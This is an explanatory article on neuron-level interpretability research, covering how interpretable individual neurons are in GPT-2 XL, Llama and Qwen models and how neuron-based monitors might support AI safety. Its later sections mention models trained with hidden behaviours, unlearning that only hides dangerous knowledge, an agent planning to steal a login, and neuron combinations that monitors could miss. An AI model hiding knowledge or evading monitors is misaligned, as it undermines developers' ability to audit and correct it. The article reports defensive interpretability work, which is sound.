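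One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata can explain how each use grew out of the one before, so the neuron isn't an arbitrary mixture. But someone who knew only that it detected "iy" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself". According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely.

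Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer one. It reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. The improvement is still large, but he used better tools and may have applied a different standard.

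### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons can look less coherent than they are when judged only by what activates them, and not also by what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the Bible. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, because John is also the name of the author of the fourth Gospel.

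Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't show that each neuron represents only one concept. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons were generally related to the fact, so a reader could recognise the parts even though no single neuron stored it.

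*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, tested whether descriptions of neurons predict what the neurons do in a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's expert networks, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. People would have much less to read if they could ignore those activations.

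However, a developer would need about 60% more training computation to offset the 2.9% rise in loss, if loss fell with computation at the same rate as in Madsen and colleagues' ordinary autoregressive models. This is only a rough estimate because the two sets of models differ, but it suggests that the weak activations still contribute to performance.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That accuracy is less useful for finding rare events. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the model misjudges 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. The model would raise about 50 false alarms for each real case, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

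The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions. This restored 73% of the most performance that such a replacement could restore. The descriptions therefore capture much, but not all, of what these neurons do when they fire strongly. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

### From neurons to behaviour

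Knowing what each neuron does may not be enough to predict what the network will do. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but the number of combinations is a real difficulty. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a behaviour may depend on hundreds of neurons in different layers.

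If 2% to 4% of poles are unexplained, a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, would have 40,000 to 80,000 poles that nobody understands. These may be harmless, but an auditor can't assume so, because a rare and dangerous behaviour could easily depend on neurons that seldom fire.

Readable neurons are already useful for narrower jobs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text without training a new detector. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. In another test, most methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared only to hide it.

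That last result matters for control because a model whose knowledge is hidden can give the same wrong answers as one whose knowledge is gone. Inspecting the model's internals may let developers tell the two apart before someone recovers the hidden knowledge.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to break networks down into parts and understand them fully, but now gives more weight to uses that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so the team wants monitors that read internal activity directly.

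If these monitors work, developers could recover some of the legibility they lose when models write less, without making the models less capable. But developers would still have to know what to look for. A monitor built on neurons for passwords and deception might catch an agent planning to steal a login, but it could miss a plan that relies on a combination of neurons nobody has thought to check.
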